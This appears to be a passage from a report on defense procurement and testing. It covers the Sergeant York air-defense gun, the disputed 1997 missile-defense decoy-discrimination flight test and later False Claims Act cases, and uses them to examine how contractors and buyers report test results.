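In February 1977 the US Army began a program to build an armored vehicle that would travel with its tanks and shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The vehicle, called the Sergeant York, had a crew of three and two 40 mm guns aimed by radar and computer. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion and to have the first unit ready for combat in six and a half years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program in August 1985, after Ford Aerospace had delivered 64.

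The Army ran most of the important tests and also wanted to buy the gun, so many of the people judging the results had their own reasons to want the gun to pass. The fullest account is GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a review that began before the program ended.

### What the automation did

The Army wanted a gun that could hit distant aircraft in any weather. According to Stars and Stripes (1985), the longer range required bigger shells, which cut the rate of fire to about 600 rounds a minute. The Vulcan, which the new gun was meant to replace, could fire up to 3,000. The designers compensated with shells that burst near the target, and used radar, a laser and a computer to aim the gun. By several estimates, this control system added as much as $2 million to the price of a $6.5 million weapon.

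*Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989) describes how the crew and the machine shared the work. In the fastest mode, the system chose the most threatening target within a set range, swung the turret toward it and calculated how far ahead and how high to aim. A display cue blinked if the target was beyond the recommended range and turned solid when it came within range. The gunner watched through the sight and decided whether to fire. The crew could also pick a target with a cursor, or aim by eye and measure the distance with a laser.

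Officials who knew the test results told Stars and Stripes that the software never learned to separate low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from trees, rocks and hills. The radar detected motion, and a hovering helicopter hardly moves apart from its blades. Aircraft that dodged were a separate problem, because the computer had to predict where they would be when the shells arrived. The Army admitted this openly. "Of course DIVAD will miss if the target jinks," the general in charge told the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who reported it in the Washington Monthly in 1984. (DIVAD, for "division air defense," was the gun's other name.)

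The best-known story about the gun is that it once aimed at a latrine fan. *Shooting Down a Loser*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times editorial, credits the story to congressional investigators and explains that the system was looking for spinning helicopter blades. Adam warned in *The Sergeant York gun* (1987) that not all the published stories were necessarily true, and gave this one as an example. Easterbrook reports that Ford officials asked the reporter who broke the story to call the target a "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead, which makes the story more believable.

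Babbitt and her colleagues analyzed 271 simulated engagements from the Army's 1985 tests, using data the vehicles had recorded automatically. Some of the data suggested that the automation had slowed the gun's response. The cancellation cut short much of the original data processing, and they published this valuable evidence four years later.

### Orders that came due by the calendar

Five teams of contractors submitted proposals. In January 1978 the Army gave fixed-price development contracts to two of them, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, and set the length of the competition at 29 months. Both had to use an existing tank chassis and proven components. The Army set 12 firm requirements and ranked another 43 that the companies could trade away to cut costs. Ford, for example, left out night vision.

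To speed up the program, the Army limited its oversight of the companies. It held a two-day design review at each company every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' own reports. It also restricted other officials' access to the companies' information, partly to protect trade secrets. Charles Bernard, who directed land warfare programs at the Pentagon, told Stars and Stripes that he asked the Army's program manager in 1978 how the gun was doing and that the manager couldn't tell him. Bernard thought the Pentagon could have learned of the problems much earlier if the hands-off policy had been less extreme.

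The two prototypes competed in a "shoot-off" between June and November 1980. They arrived so unfinished that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration. According to Easterbrook, the target drones flew in straight lines and Ford's gun hit 9 of them while its rival hit 19, but the Army chose Ford. GAO did not question the Army's preference, but thought the Army might have been wiser to develop both prototypes further before choosing, as GAO had recommended that January.

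The May 1981 contract paid Ford to finish developing the gun and gave the Army three production options at prices set during the competition. The Army could order 50 guns in May 1982, 96 a year later and 130 (later cut to 117) a year after that. None of the options required the gun to have passed a test.

The tests gave the Army reasons to wait. A check test that ended in January 1982 found that Ford had not fixed all the faults from the shoot-off, but Army and Pentagon officials supported the first order because the gun met most of its requirements. The Army then tried three times to run a long reliability and durability test before its test agencies declared the prototype unfit for testing. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) urged the Army to establish whether the gun was reliable before placing the second order. The Army placed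 the order that fiscal year anyway.

Army officials argued that a delay would lose them a good price, which was a reasonable worry given the contract. The target price was $350.1 million for the first 50 guns, or about $7 million each, and $438.5 million for the next 96, or about $4.6 million each. Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. By then the Army had ordered 146 guns for a total target price of $788.6 million.

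These options were therefore not outcome-contingent in the usual sense, because Ford didn't need a good score to receive the first two orders. Army officials were the ones who stood to lose something if they paused to review the results. In early 1984, however, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering told the Army not to exercise the third option until it had solid test results.

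### What each party reported

Ford and the Army began testing the first production gun in March 1984. That September, Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that Ford itself counted 18 of 26 contract specifications as met and listed the other eight as unmet, partly met or awaiting analysis. Those eight included the gun's reaction time, its ability to classify targets and its chance of hitting an aircraft that was not maneuvering.

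Ford had thus reported failures in some of the gun's basic functions. Its assessment was weak because its count gave hitting an aircraft in straight flight the same weight as any other specification. The Army's project office had not finished checking Ford's figures when Connor testified. In the government's part of the test, the gun passed on five of ten characteristics.

A larger test of production guns ran from December 1984 to May 1985. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87 percent, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the guns was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures but ran for 36. The whole weapon was required to run for 37 hours between failures but ran for 21. The gun also failed to identify certain incoming objects correctly.

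The operational test, from April to June 1985, was the first attempt to assess the gun in a realistic battle. Forces protected by the Sergeant York fought simulated air attacks in 30-minute trials, and so did forces protected by the Vulcan. The Army had decided beforehand that the new gun would count as effective if it reduced losses to air attack by 27 to 36 percent compared with the Vulcan. There were 51 valid trials. Four groups then judged the results:

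| Who judged | Method | Verdict on the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Army Combat Developments Experimentation Center | Gave most weight to over 1,200 chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army Operational Test and Evaluation Agency | Compared losses, leaving out some trials | Met the Army's criterion, which had limitations |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Compared losses | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with faults to correct |
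| DOT&E | Reviewed the same data | Ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

The second verdict depended on something close to a no-test ruling. The Army's test agency removed some trials because it judged that the aircraft in them had posed no threat to the defended forces. This is defensible, since a gun can't reduce losses that would not have occurred anyway. But the agency removed the trials while analyzing a completed test, which shrank a sample that the experimentation center already considered too small. GAO did not report how many trials the agency removed or whether the gun would have met the criterion with them included.

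The Pentagon objected to GAO's account of this sequence. It said the experimentation center's report was an early "quick look," written before every trial had been analyzed in detail, and that the later assessment was more favorable because the data were better. It also noted that the Army had acknowledged that the gun failed against helicopters hovering beyond its range.

The reliability results were less open to interpretation. The Army wanted the gun to be available for operations 90 percent of the time, but its own test agency found that it was available no more than 64 percent of the time. When the agency included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork as downtime, it estimated 33 percent.

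The clearest documented case of selective reporting was the Army's. Connor told the senators about a durability test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired only about 3,600 rounds because time ran short, and traveled less than 300 miles because its subsystems kept failing. The data sheet that went to Congress included only the fact that there had been fewer events than planned. This was true, but it left out the repeated breakdowns.

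### The radar reflectors

In July 1984, on Weinberger's orders, the Army tested three production guns for five days at Fort Bliss, Texas. Easterbrook alleged in the Washington Monthly that the test was rigged. By his account, the gun could not find a helicopter drone fitted with one radar reflector, so the testers added reflectors until there were four, and the gun then hit the drone.

The reflectors were lenses that concentrate a radar beam and send it back toward its source, which makes a small object look larger on radar. Army officers said they used them because Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone. The reflectors would make the test more realistic if they added only enough to match a helicopter's size on radar. A Pentagon radar expert, whom Easterbrook did not name, called the test "a total fraud" and said they added many times more than that.

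Both sides therefore agreed that the drone carried reflectors but disagreed about how strong they were. The exact test results were classified. The claim that the testers added reflectors one at a time until the gun succeeded rests on Easterbrook's account, and he had been attacking the gun in print since 1982. If the claim is true, the testers were adjusting the target to suit the gun, whatever the reflectors' original purpose.

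Other parts of Easterbrook's description conflict with Connor's testimony. Easterbrook wrote that the test consisted only of shooting at a helicopter drone, with no radar jammers operating. Connor testified that the testers also assessed the gun against ground targets, against multiple air targets and under jamming, and that they reported it did poorly against jamming at longer distances. GAO later called the results inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the numbers too small. The public evidence supports GAO's criticism much better than it supports a charge of fraud.

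Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All*, a later history, attributes the reflector charge to Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican and former fighter pilot. Smith may well have repeated it, but Stars and Stripes' *Problems with antiaircraft gun reported* (1985) described a different accusation at the time. After watching tapes of the tests, Smith said the Army had blown up target drones after the gun fired at them, to give a false impression of success. Army officials answered that they had destroyed the drones for straying outside the safety zone. The tapes alone could not establish why the Army destroyed them. Whether the scorers had counted those drones as hits would matter more, but the newspaper did not report that.

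Both accusations were against the Army, but Ford had some influence over the July 1984 test, where it handled maintenance, repairs and data reduction (processing raw recordings into results). The Army was also investigating whether Ford had broken conflict-of-interest rules by hiring four retired officers who had worked on the gun, some of whom later helped the company prepare for tests. None of this establishes that Ford falsified a result. The Justice Department's claim against the company concerned labor bills, and Ford settled it for $200,000 without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ford Aerospace Settles Sgt. York Weapons Dispute* (1989).

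### Congress creates DOT&E

Congress created DOT&E in Public Law 98-94, dated September 24, 1983. The law barred a full production decision on a major weapon until the director had reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress that operational testing was adequate and had confirmed the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The rule did not apply to the Sergeant York because the Army had already decided to produce it, but the new office reviewed the gun's tests.

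DOT&E's first director, John Krings, took office in April 1985, the month the operational test began. In the office's *FY 1987 Annual Report* (1988), he wrote that officials had too often advanced programs based on "overly optimistic characterizations of program progress." He considered independent reporting most important where development and production overlap, because the government commits so much money before the usual tests are possible. By then the office had an authorized staff of 39 to oversee 156 programs.

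In autumn 1984 Weinberger asked Congress to withhold $379.7 million intended for the guns until further testing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Funding for antiaircraft guns to be withheld pending tests* (1984). Congress authorized money for a third order, of 117 more guns, but would not release it until Weinberger certified that the weapon "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract," a requirement quoted in Time.

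This condition was demanding, because a gun that met 141 of 163 specifications still fell short of it, but it was the wrong one for deciding whether soldiers should have the gun. Ford's warranty used the same standard. It required the company to correct design faults at no extra cost to the Army, which was unusually broad protection for the time, but it covered only faults that showed up against the contract specifications in a controlled test. If the gun had met all 163 specifications and still failed to protect tanks in the operational test, Weinberger could have certified it and Ford would have owed the Army nothing.

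On August 22, 1985, Weinberger heard the competing assessments. The Army recommended completing the third order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly*. The Army had told him that another $200 million would bring the total to 263 guns, since suppliers had already made many of the parts. Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment instead and cancelled the program five days later. He said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). GAO counted 64 guns delivered, while newspapers usually reported 65 built.

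The cancellation may have left Ford better off. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) cites sources close to the company who said it had expected to lose over $200 million on the fixed-price contract, though another source called this greatly exaggerated. Under the third order, Ford would also have had to correct hardware faults at its own expense. James Maloney, a retired general, thought the company had not lobbied vigorously to save the gun. But a government official noted that the cancellation removed any chance of recovering the losses on later orders.

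The program ultimately cost taxpayers $1.445 billion. The government ended the contract for its own convenience and did not declare Ford in default. Some critics wanted a default, which could have made Ford liable for that sum, but Army officials felt that the company had kept to the letter of its contract.

### Payment terms, haste and a gun with too short a range

GAO said the fixed-price options kept costs stable but also put pressure on officials to proceed. It concluded that officials gave the favorable prices too much weight even when the gun had serious faults and had not demonstrated critical abilities. The Pentagon agreed with this conclusion.

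But the options can't explain why the gun worked badly. GAO attributed the delay in fielding it to both the purchasing strategy and technical problems, and could not determine how much each had contributed. It did not blame the strategy for the technical problems, because any complex weapon can have them. Combining a radar, guns and a chassis that were each already proven was much harder than the Army had expected.

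GAO compared the Sergeant York with the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a truck-sized rocket launcher that the Army bought in a similar way, with two competing companies, one combined test and a contract with options for early production. The launcher reached troops in just over six years, only four months late. It was a simpler weapon that needed no radar and didn't have to find individual moving targets. The Army had also scheduled an operational test of production launchers before the decision on full production, whereas the original plan for the Sergeant York put that test afterward. GAO examined the launcher only briefly, and one successful program is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that early production options are less risky when the technology is simple and a realistic test comes before the largest order.

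Haste did more damage than the options because it left officials with too little information. Testing less was meant to save time, but it caused delays that used up much of the saving. The program manager had warned in May 1978 that there might not be enough information to justify the budget. He was soon proved right, and the lack of data contributed to the loss of the first year's production money, which delayed the production decision by 18 months. By August 1985 the Army expected to have the gun ready in March 1987, ten years after the program started.

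Even fully honest reporting could not have solved the problem with the gun's range requirement. The gun could reach about four kilometers, but Pentagon officials set the standard at six after reports from Afghanistan of Soviet helicopters that could fire missiles from that distance. In the 1985 test, pilots playing Soviet forces hovered up to six kilometers away and destroyed the forces the gun was defending. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary, told Stars and Stripes that the Army had tried to point out the obvious mismatch. The Army had also argued that Soviet pilots could not hit targets from so far away in the hills and cloud of Europe. Ambrose was not a neutral source, since by Easterbrook's account he had overseen the gun's development as a vice president of Ford Aerospace. But Easterbrook, who thought the gun useless, also considered the long-range threat largely theoretical.

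The Army's own wish to proceed with the gun seems to best explain how it reported the tests. According to Easterbrook, it had fought for such a gun through two earlier projects that failed. By 1984 its chief of staff was arguing that stopping would waste the $1.5 billion already spent. The accusations of rigged tests date mainly from 1984 and 1985, when the third order had come to depend on the results. This timing fits the theory that tying money to a test encourages distortion, although here the buyer had as much reason as the seller to want the gun to pass.

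The 1983 law closed only part of the gap because it required DOT&E's report before full production, and the Army had committed itself to the Sergeant York earlier, in the initial production orders. In its draft review, GAO recommended realistic operational testing before any production decision. After the Pentagon commented, GAO asked only that accelerated programs identify major shortcomings before the first order.

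## Missile-defense software and the 1997 flight test

In June 1997 the Pentagon flew a Boeing infrared sensor past a mock nuclear warhead and a group of decoys in space. The contractors wrote the reports on this test, whereas the Army had run and reported most of the Sergeant York tests itself. Boeing and its subcontractor TRW were competing for a place in the national missile defense program when they described how well TRW's software had told the warhead from the decoys. Of the older cases, this one most resembles an AI company reporting on its own model.

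GAO published two reviews of the test on February 28, 2002, under the same main title. *Missile Defense* (2002) covers the allegations of Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired, and the companion report covers those of an MIT professor. Neither review established whether the software had worked, because nobody outside the two companies had repeated the analysis from the raw data.

### How the software was meant to find the warhead

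A missile-defense interceptor carries a "kill vehicle," which separates from its rocket above the atmosphere and destroys an incoming warhead by crashing into it. The attacker may release balloons and lightweight copies of the warhead as decoys. There is no air to slow the lighter objects, so they travel alongside the warhead, and the kill vehicle has to choose which object to hit as it closes in.

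Boeing's sensor recorded the infrared radiation, or heat, from each object while it was in view. Hotter objects look brighter to such a sensor, and the signal fluctuates if an object tumbles. TRW's software reduced each signal to a few characteristics, called features, and compared them with reference data, the features each object was predicted to show at each point in the flight. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

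The software was a classification algorithm, although it did not learn from examples as a neural network does. TRW ran 1,000 simulations to produce the reference data for the 1997 test, so the software could work only if the engineers had predicted the targets' appearance accurately. They also had to keep the predictions unchanged afterward. Ghoshroy (2005), GAO's lead technical analyst on the case, pointed out in a letter to Congressman Howard Berman that anyone who can change the reference data after a flight can make almost any signals match.

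TRW had also planned to add an Extended Kalman Filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to extract more features. Schwartz, whom TRW hired in September 1995, helped evaluate it. In February 1996 she told the company that the filter could not extract the key features from various objects, and demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon and Rockwell, then the prime contractor. TRW fired her in March, and she sued in April. That October the company removed the filter from its software, saying the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it.

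### What Boeing and TRW stood to win

The Pentagon gave kill-vehicle contracts to three companies in 1990 and planned to use the best design in a later missile-defense program. By 1997 the remaining competitors were Boeing, which had taken over parts of Rockwell, and the company that is now Raytheon. According to Ghoshroy, research and development on the kill vehicle had cost $800 million by the time of GAO's review, and the 1997 test alone cost $100 million.

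The contract reimbursed costs regardless of the test result, and program officials told GAO that the flight was an early experiment that would not decide any award. This is consistent with Cosumano (1997), in which the program manager wrote about a week after the flight that its primary purpose was to view and collect data on a representative set of targets. The commercial pressure came from competition with Raytheon, whose sensor was due to fly past the same kinds of targets the following January. A poor report on Boeing's sensor would have given the Pentagon a reason to prefer Raytheon's. However, neither GAO review links the wording of the reports to the competition, so this motive is an inference.

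The competition also limited oversight. Officials in the project office did not want to help one competitor more than the other, and told GAO they relied more on "insight" into the companies' work than on oversight. They placed an engineer at Boeing who could report problems but had no authority to give technical direction, and left Boeing to supervise TRW. The contract required Boeing to declare that its technical data were complete and accurate "to the best of its knowledge and belief." Boeing officials said this required them only to check that TRW's analysis seemed reasonable, not to verify it.

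Boeing's design lost anyway. In April 1998 Boeing became the lead integrator for the whole missile-defense system and then chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. Ghoshroy attributed the choice to legal threats from Raytheon, which had accused Boeing of stealing its technology. The Pentagon kept Boeing's version as a backup until mid-2000, when it ended the funding, which also ended TRW's work on the software.

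### Seventeen seconds out of 54

On June 24, 1997, a missile launched from California released the mock warhead and eight decoys over the Pacific. Another rocket carried Boeing's sensor past them, and the sensor sent its recordings to the ground. An MIT committee report (2006) noted that TRW's software was not part of the flight. Just before the launch, program officials had decided that the flight was also a good opportunity to assess the software, although the tools for processing the data did not exist yet. A Boeing engineer therefore tracked the objects through the recordings by hand, and TRW ran a ground version of its software on the results. In a real interception, the kill vehicle would have to do this tracking itself.

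An obstruction in the gas flow stopped the sensor from cooling properly, and its detectors ran 20 to 30 percent hotter than intended. A faulty power supply added noise, which the sensor often registered as objects that were not there. These false detections were more than 200 times Boeing's own limit. Before the flight, Boeing knew about the cooling and power problems and had waived most of its numerical requirements.

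Experts disagreed about how much harm the cooling failure did. GAO hired sensor specialists from Utah State University, who found that the heat had shortened the sensor's detection range by about 7 percent and blamed most of the false detections on the power supply. They did not examine how the noise affected the software's ability to recognize a warhead. In *A Summary of Technical Findings that Result from the Cooling System Failure*, MIT professor Postol (2002) calculated that the range had fallen from 460 kilometers to 90 or less, which would have left less than 12 seconds of good data instead of 60. He concluded that the experiment had produced no usable data.

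Boeing reported that the sensor had collected target signals for about 54 seconds. TRW based its claim of success on about a third of that time, which Godfrey (2007) puts at 17 seconds in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*. On Postol's timeline, the analyzed stretch runs from 33 to 16 seconds before the sensor's closest approach, when the targets were between 241 and 117 kilometers away.

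TRW had a reasonable explanation for leaving out the early data. The sensor's temperature was still fluctuating, the signals kept dropping out, and each interruption would have made the software start again. Godfrey found general agreement that these data were of little use.

TRW's reason for leaving out the last few seconds of data is more disputed. Schwartz alleged that TRW omitted them because the software had picked a decoy. Government reviewers said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO checked the infrared frames and found that TRW had left out several seconds of data from before that point. Boeing then said the images had begun to blur as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen on a collision course.

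An analysis for Godfrey's inquiry identified about seven more seconds of useful data. During those seconds the software still ranked the mock warhead first, but its estimate for one decoy rose sharply. Some critics thought that as many as 11 extra seconds were usable and that the software would eventually have chosen the decoy. GAO could not determine who was right because the contractors' reports did not cover the whole flight. As with the no-test rulings in the drone example, TRW's exclusions could all have had good technical reasons and still have improved its result.

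The changes to the reference data raise a similar problem. One change was routine, because TRW had to leave out the predictions for the seconds it was not analyzing. But the contractors also said in December 1997 that TRW had altered the model that generated the predictions. With the new reference data, the software gave more weight to the mock warhead and selected it as the target. The contractors presented this as preparation for the next flight, and engineers do need to correct faulty models. Success on the old recordings is still weak evidence that the software worked, because the engineers already knew which object was the mock warhead when they changed the model. Ghoshroy wrote that GAO's team had confirmed Schwartz's complaint about unexplained changes to the reference data between the first two reports, but GAO's published review does not include that finding.

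In *Attachment C of Letter to White House Chief of Staff*, an annotated set of investigators' documents, Postol also alleged that the analysts had removed one target from the data because the software could not tell it from the mock warhead. He inferred this motive from the fact that they never put the target back.

### From "excellent" to a third of the signals

The contractors revealed the test's limitations over almost eight months:

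| Date | What the contractors claimed | Limitations they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 (briefing charts) | The test met its main objectives, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys | None of the main ones |
| August 22, 1997 (full report) | The test was a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent" | Poor cooling, noisy power supply, many false detections, data lost while the launch vehicle turned |
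| December 11, 1997 (briefing) | Fixes for most problems were complete or under way | Low probability of detection, inconsistent calibration, low confidence about two objects, one object's rising rank |
| April 1, 1998 (revised addendum) | The software still ranked the mock warhead first | Analysis of only about a third of the signals, matching cuts to the reference data, failure of code meant to fill gaps in the signals |

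The body of the August 22 report described the faults, but its summary said that later analysis had confirmed the "excellent" performance and normal operation of all the sensor's subsystems. When GAO asked Boeing to justify the word "excellent", company officials replied that they knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data at such temperatures, and that the sensor's background-noise suppression had worked perfectly. This view is defensible for an experiment, but few readers would guess from "excellent" that false detections were more than 200 times the limit.

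Some of the reported measurements changed too. In August the contractors reported that the sensor had met its requirement for probability of detection, the chance that it registers an object that is present. In December they reported that the same probability was lower than expected. Boeing's chief scientist later said that the flight had been too short to measure it accurately.

The contractors also reported in August that the sensor had detected the targets from farther away than required. A revised version of the report gave the distance as about two-thirds of the "nominal" range. Boeing engineers told GAO that both statements were true because the nominal range was much longer than the required one, but neither company could supply a document confirming this.

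The project office's deputy manager told GAO that his staff had not passed the problems on to others in the Pentagon because his office was responsible for the Boeing contract. On April 22, 1998, three weeks after the addendum, the head of the Pentagon's missile-defense organization told a congressional subcommittee that the program had conducted "two very successful" kill-vehicle flight tests, a statement Postol quotes in his slides. It is unclear whether he knew about the excluded data.

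### Did the contractors disclose enough?

GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations in the reports they wrote between August 1997 and April 1998. Together, the reports gave the project office enough information to understand the test. GAO criticized words such as "success" and "excellent" because nobody had defined them and readers could interpret them differently. TRW said in a statement that GAO had found it "acted properly."

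The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reports that GAO "found no fraud," which is accurate but easy to misread. In a letter to Berman and Senator Charles Grassley, GAO (2006) explained that it had not tried to decide whether the companies had made false claims, because Schwartz's suit was still before the courts. GAO had changed its question from whether the contractors falsified data to whether they disclosed the key results. It added that it had seen no concrete evidence that they intentionally hid anything and would have referred any sign of fraud to the Justice Department.

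The dates are less favorable to the companies. The first written admission that TRW had used only a third of the signals came more than seven months after the claim of success. It was part of a response to questions from the project office; Nichols Research, which helped the office monitor the contractors; and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which was already investigating Schwartz's allegations. The companies might have volunteered the information without that pressure, but there is no way to confirm this from the written record.

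Officials from the project office and Nichols told GAO that the contractors had disclosed everything orally at a meeting in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a document about it. Ghoshroy doubted that the meeting took place, partly because a Nichols employee's trip report described an August 28 meeting at which Boeing declined to answer questions and referred Nichols to the written report. In a March 1998 document, Nichols was still asking Boeing to explain "significant differences" between the two August reports.

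Ghoshroy accused GAO of giving the meeting too much weight in order to protect the contractors. GAO answered that it had relied mainly on written evidence, that three internal reviews had not substantiated his allegations, and that he had signed off on the report. Ghoshroy had acknowledged signing but said he'd had little choice. The dispute over GAO's motives still rests on Ghoshroy's account against the agency's, but the dates in the table don't depend on either.

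### Reviewers who used the contractors' data

Nichols did the first government-sponsored review of the software. Its engineers checked the code line by line and ran it on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them. They made the task easier by giving the software perfect knowledge of what the warhead and decoys would look like and by using simpler groups of objects than the one in the June flight. The simulated attacks were the threats the Pentagon had told the contractors to prepare for, so the result was relevant to the contract, but the review did not test TRW's claim about the flight.

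Nichols had also planned to run the real signals through the software. It already had the code and the raw recordings, and its engineers told GAO that the work would take two weeks once they had some missing information. They never finished it, and Nichols cited limited resources. According to Ghoshroy, the engineers lacked reference data adjusted for the overheated sensor, and TRW had not supplied it despite several requests. He wrote that the engineers thought the work would cost no more than $50,000, about 1/2,000 of what he said the flight cost. By his account, the project office refused to order the work and a GAO lawyer opposed commissioning it.

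Nichols also reviewed the Kalman filter twice. In November 1996, the company's engineers concluded that the filter was unlikely to help, which partly supported Schwartz. But the project office had restricted their contact with TRW during the competition, so they had reconstructed the design from documents. In 1998, after talking to TRW's engineers, they corrected their copy and found that the filter could perform well against simple threats. They admitted that they did not fully understand why the corrections helped.

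The lead criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a program it was paid to support, so the program office requested a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group drawn from federally funded research centers. Five scientists took part, two of them from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In January 1999 they reported that TRW's software was well designed and that their own version of its main functions gave essentially the same results. They also called TRW's software fragile, because it was unlikely to work if the targets looked different from what the reference data predicted.

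These scientists used the contractors' own processed data. Boeing had processed the signals, TRW had processed them again, and TRW supplied only the third of them that it had analyzed. The team built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. A team member told GAO that relying on the companies' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data. With this data, the team could catch an error in TRW's calculations but could not determine whether TRW had chosen or prepared the data fairly. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim, and it did not repeat the analysis itself.

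Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the team's members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. The program office had wanted people who already understood the subject to save time, but the review took about eight months instead of the planned one or two.

Postol later called the team's report fraudulent. MIT wanted to investigate but could not use the report because it was classified. The Pentagon eventually gave the job to Godfrey, an Air Force research director, who interviewed nearly 50 people. He found that the team should have discussed the sensor's problems and could have analyzed seven more seconds of data. He did not consider either omission research misconduct, because the few intended readers already knew about the sensor and the choice of data was partly a matter of professional judgment.

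Later flights did not settle the question either. The program had planned to send Boeing's kill vehicle against the same nine objects in its first interception attempt. When that flight took place in October 1999, the program used Raytheon's kill vehicle instead and had cut the targets to the mock warhead and one large balloon. Postol saw this as an attempt to hide the system's weakness.

Program officials told GAO that they were following an expert panel's advice to show first that they could hit a simple target. Boeing and TRW had also asked for fewer decoys, recommending four objects in December 1997, while Raytheon wanted to keep all nine. Starting with an easy test is sensible engineering, but passing it provides little evidence of how well the system would handle decoys.

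### The False Claims Act and Schwartz's suit

Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish fraud by army suppliers. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or knowingly makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

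Someone who knows about fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. The Justice Department reviews each suit and decides whether to take it over. Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of these suits succeed without the department.

Schwartz sought $500 million for the government. She claimed the software failed to distinguish decoys from warheads 90 percent of the time and later added allegations about the reports on the 1997 flight. TRW denied improperly manipulating the data.

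In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join her lawsuit. Its attorneys relied mainly on the two technical reviews, whose limits are described above. They also asked the Army whether it would have paid Boeing's invoices for TRW's work if the companies had misrepresented the software in those invoices. The Army's missile-defense command replied that it did not consider the invoices false claims, and noted that a cost-reimbursement research contract requires only a contractor's "best efforts." A separate Army legal office recommended against joining, but it had almost no record of its reasons, and its attorney on the case had read neither technical review.

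The Army's answer shows why lies about results are easier to punish in court when payment depends on those results. A false statement must be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. A company with a best-efforts contract is paid for doing the work, so it can argue that a misleading test report did not change what the government owed. If a contract pays $10 million for finding eight of ten vehicles, a false score leads directly to the payment.

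They help less against selective reporting. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full while knowing that a company has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A contractor that tells a friendly program office about a problem may therefore gain some protection even if no one else learns of it. According to Ghoshroy, a GAO lawyer had argued similarly about TRW that contractors who had told the government what they did could not be liable.

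Schwartz continued alone. In February 2003 Berman and Grassley, who had sponsored the 1986 amendments that strengthened the act, wrote to the attorney general about her suit, objecting to the possible misuse of a privilege that lets the government withhold military secrets from a court. Berman's office described the letter in *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003).

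Godfrey reports that the court eventually dismissed the suit, partly because the Pentagon had used this privilege to withhold classified documents. No jury heard the evidence. Schwartz had also sued Raytheon, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case on similar grounds in *Schwartz v. Raytheon* (2005). Whistleblowers who allege false reports about military AI could face the same obstacle when the test data are classified.

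### Steel with falsified test results

Prosecutors had much better evidence against Bradken, whose foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings for US Navy submarine hulls. The Navy required each batch of steel to pass tests of strength and toughness, some at −100 degrees Fahrenheit. Over about 30 years, the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed failing results to passing ones for more than 240 batches.

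In 2017 a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy but at first suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $10.9 million to settle civil allegations under the False Claims Act and accepted an agreement that postponed criminal prosecution. Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud, and in 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison.

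Investigators could compare the laboratory's measurements with the results Thomas had certified, and the Navy's standard was numerical. TRW's critics, by contrast, had to argue about whether several seconds of blurred signals were usable and what "excellent" meant. How payment affected the Bradken case is less clear. The foundry could sell only steel that passed, but Thomas's lawyer said she had not acted for personal gain, and she told investigators she thought the coldest test was "stupid." Prosecutors said they had no evidence that Bradken's management knew of the fraud before 2017.

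In March 2025, MORSECORP, a defense engineering company in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case over its cybersecurity. The company had scored itself and reported a 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. The case concerned computer security, not the behavior of an AI system. The score was also easier to check than most claims about AI, because the Pentagon assigns a fixed number of points to each of 110 security requirements.

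## Milestone payments and the British Ajax armored vehicle

Ajax is a crewed British Army armored vehicle, not an autonomous one. This report includes it because the public record shows in unusual detail what the buyer paid for and how warnings from test crews failed to reach the people in charge. The crews mainly complained that noise and vibration were hurting them. Instruments can measure both, yet the warnings took about 11 months to reach a minister.

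### Paying for hulls

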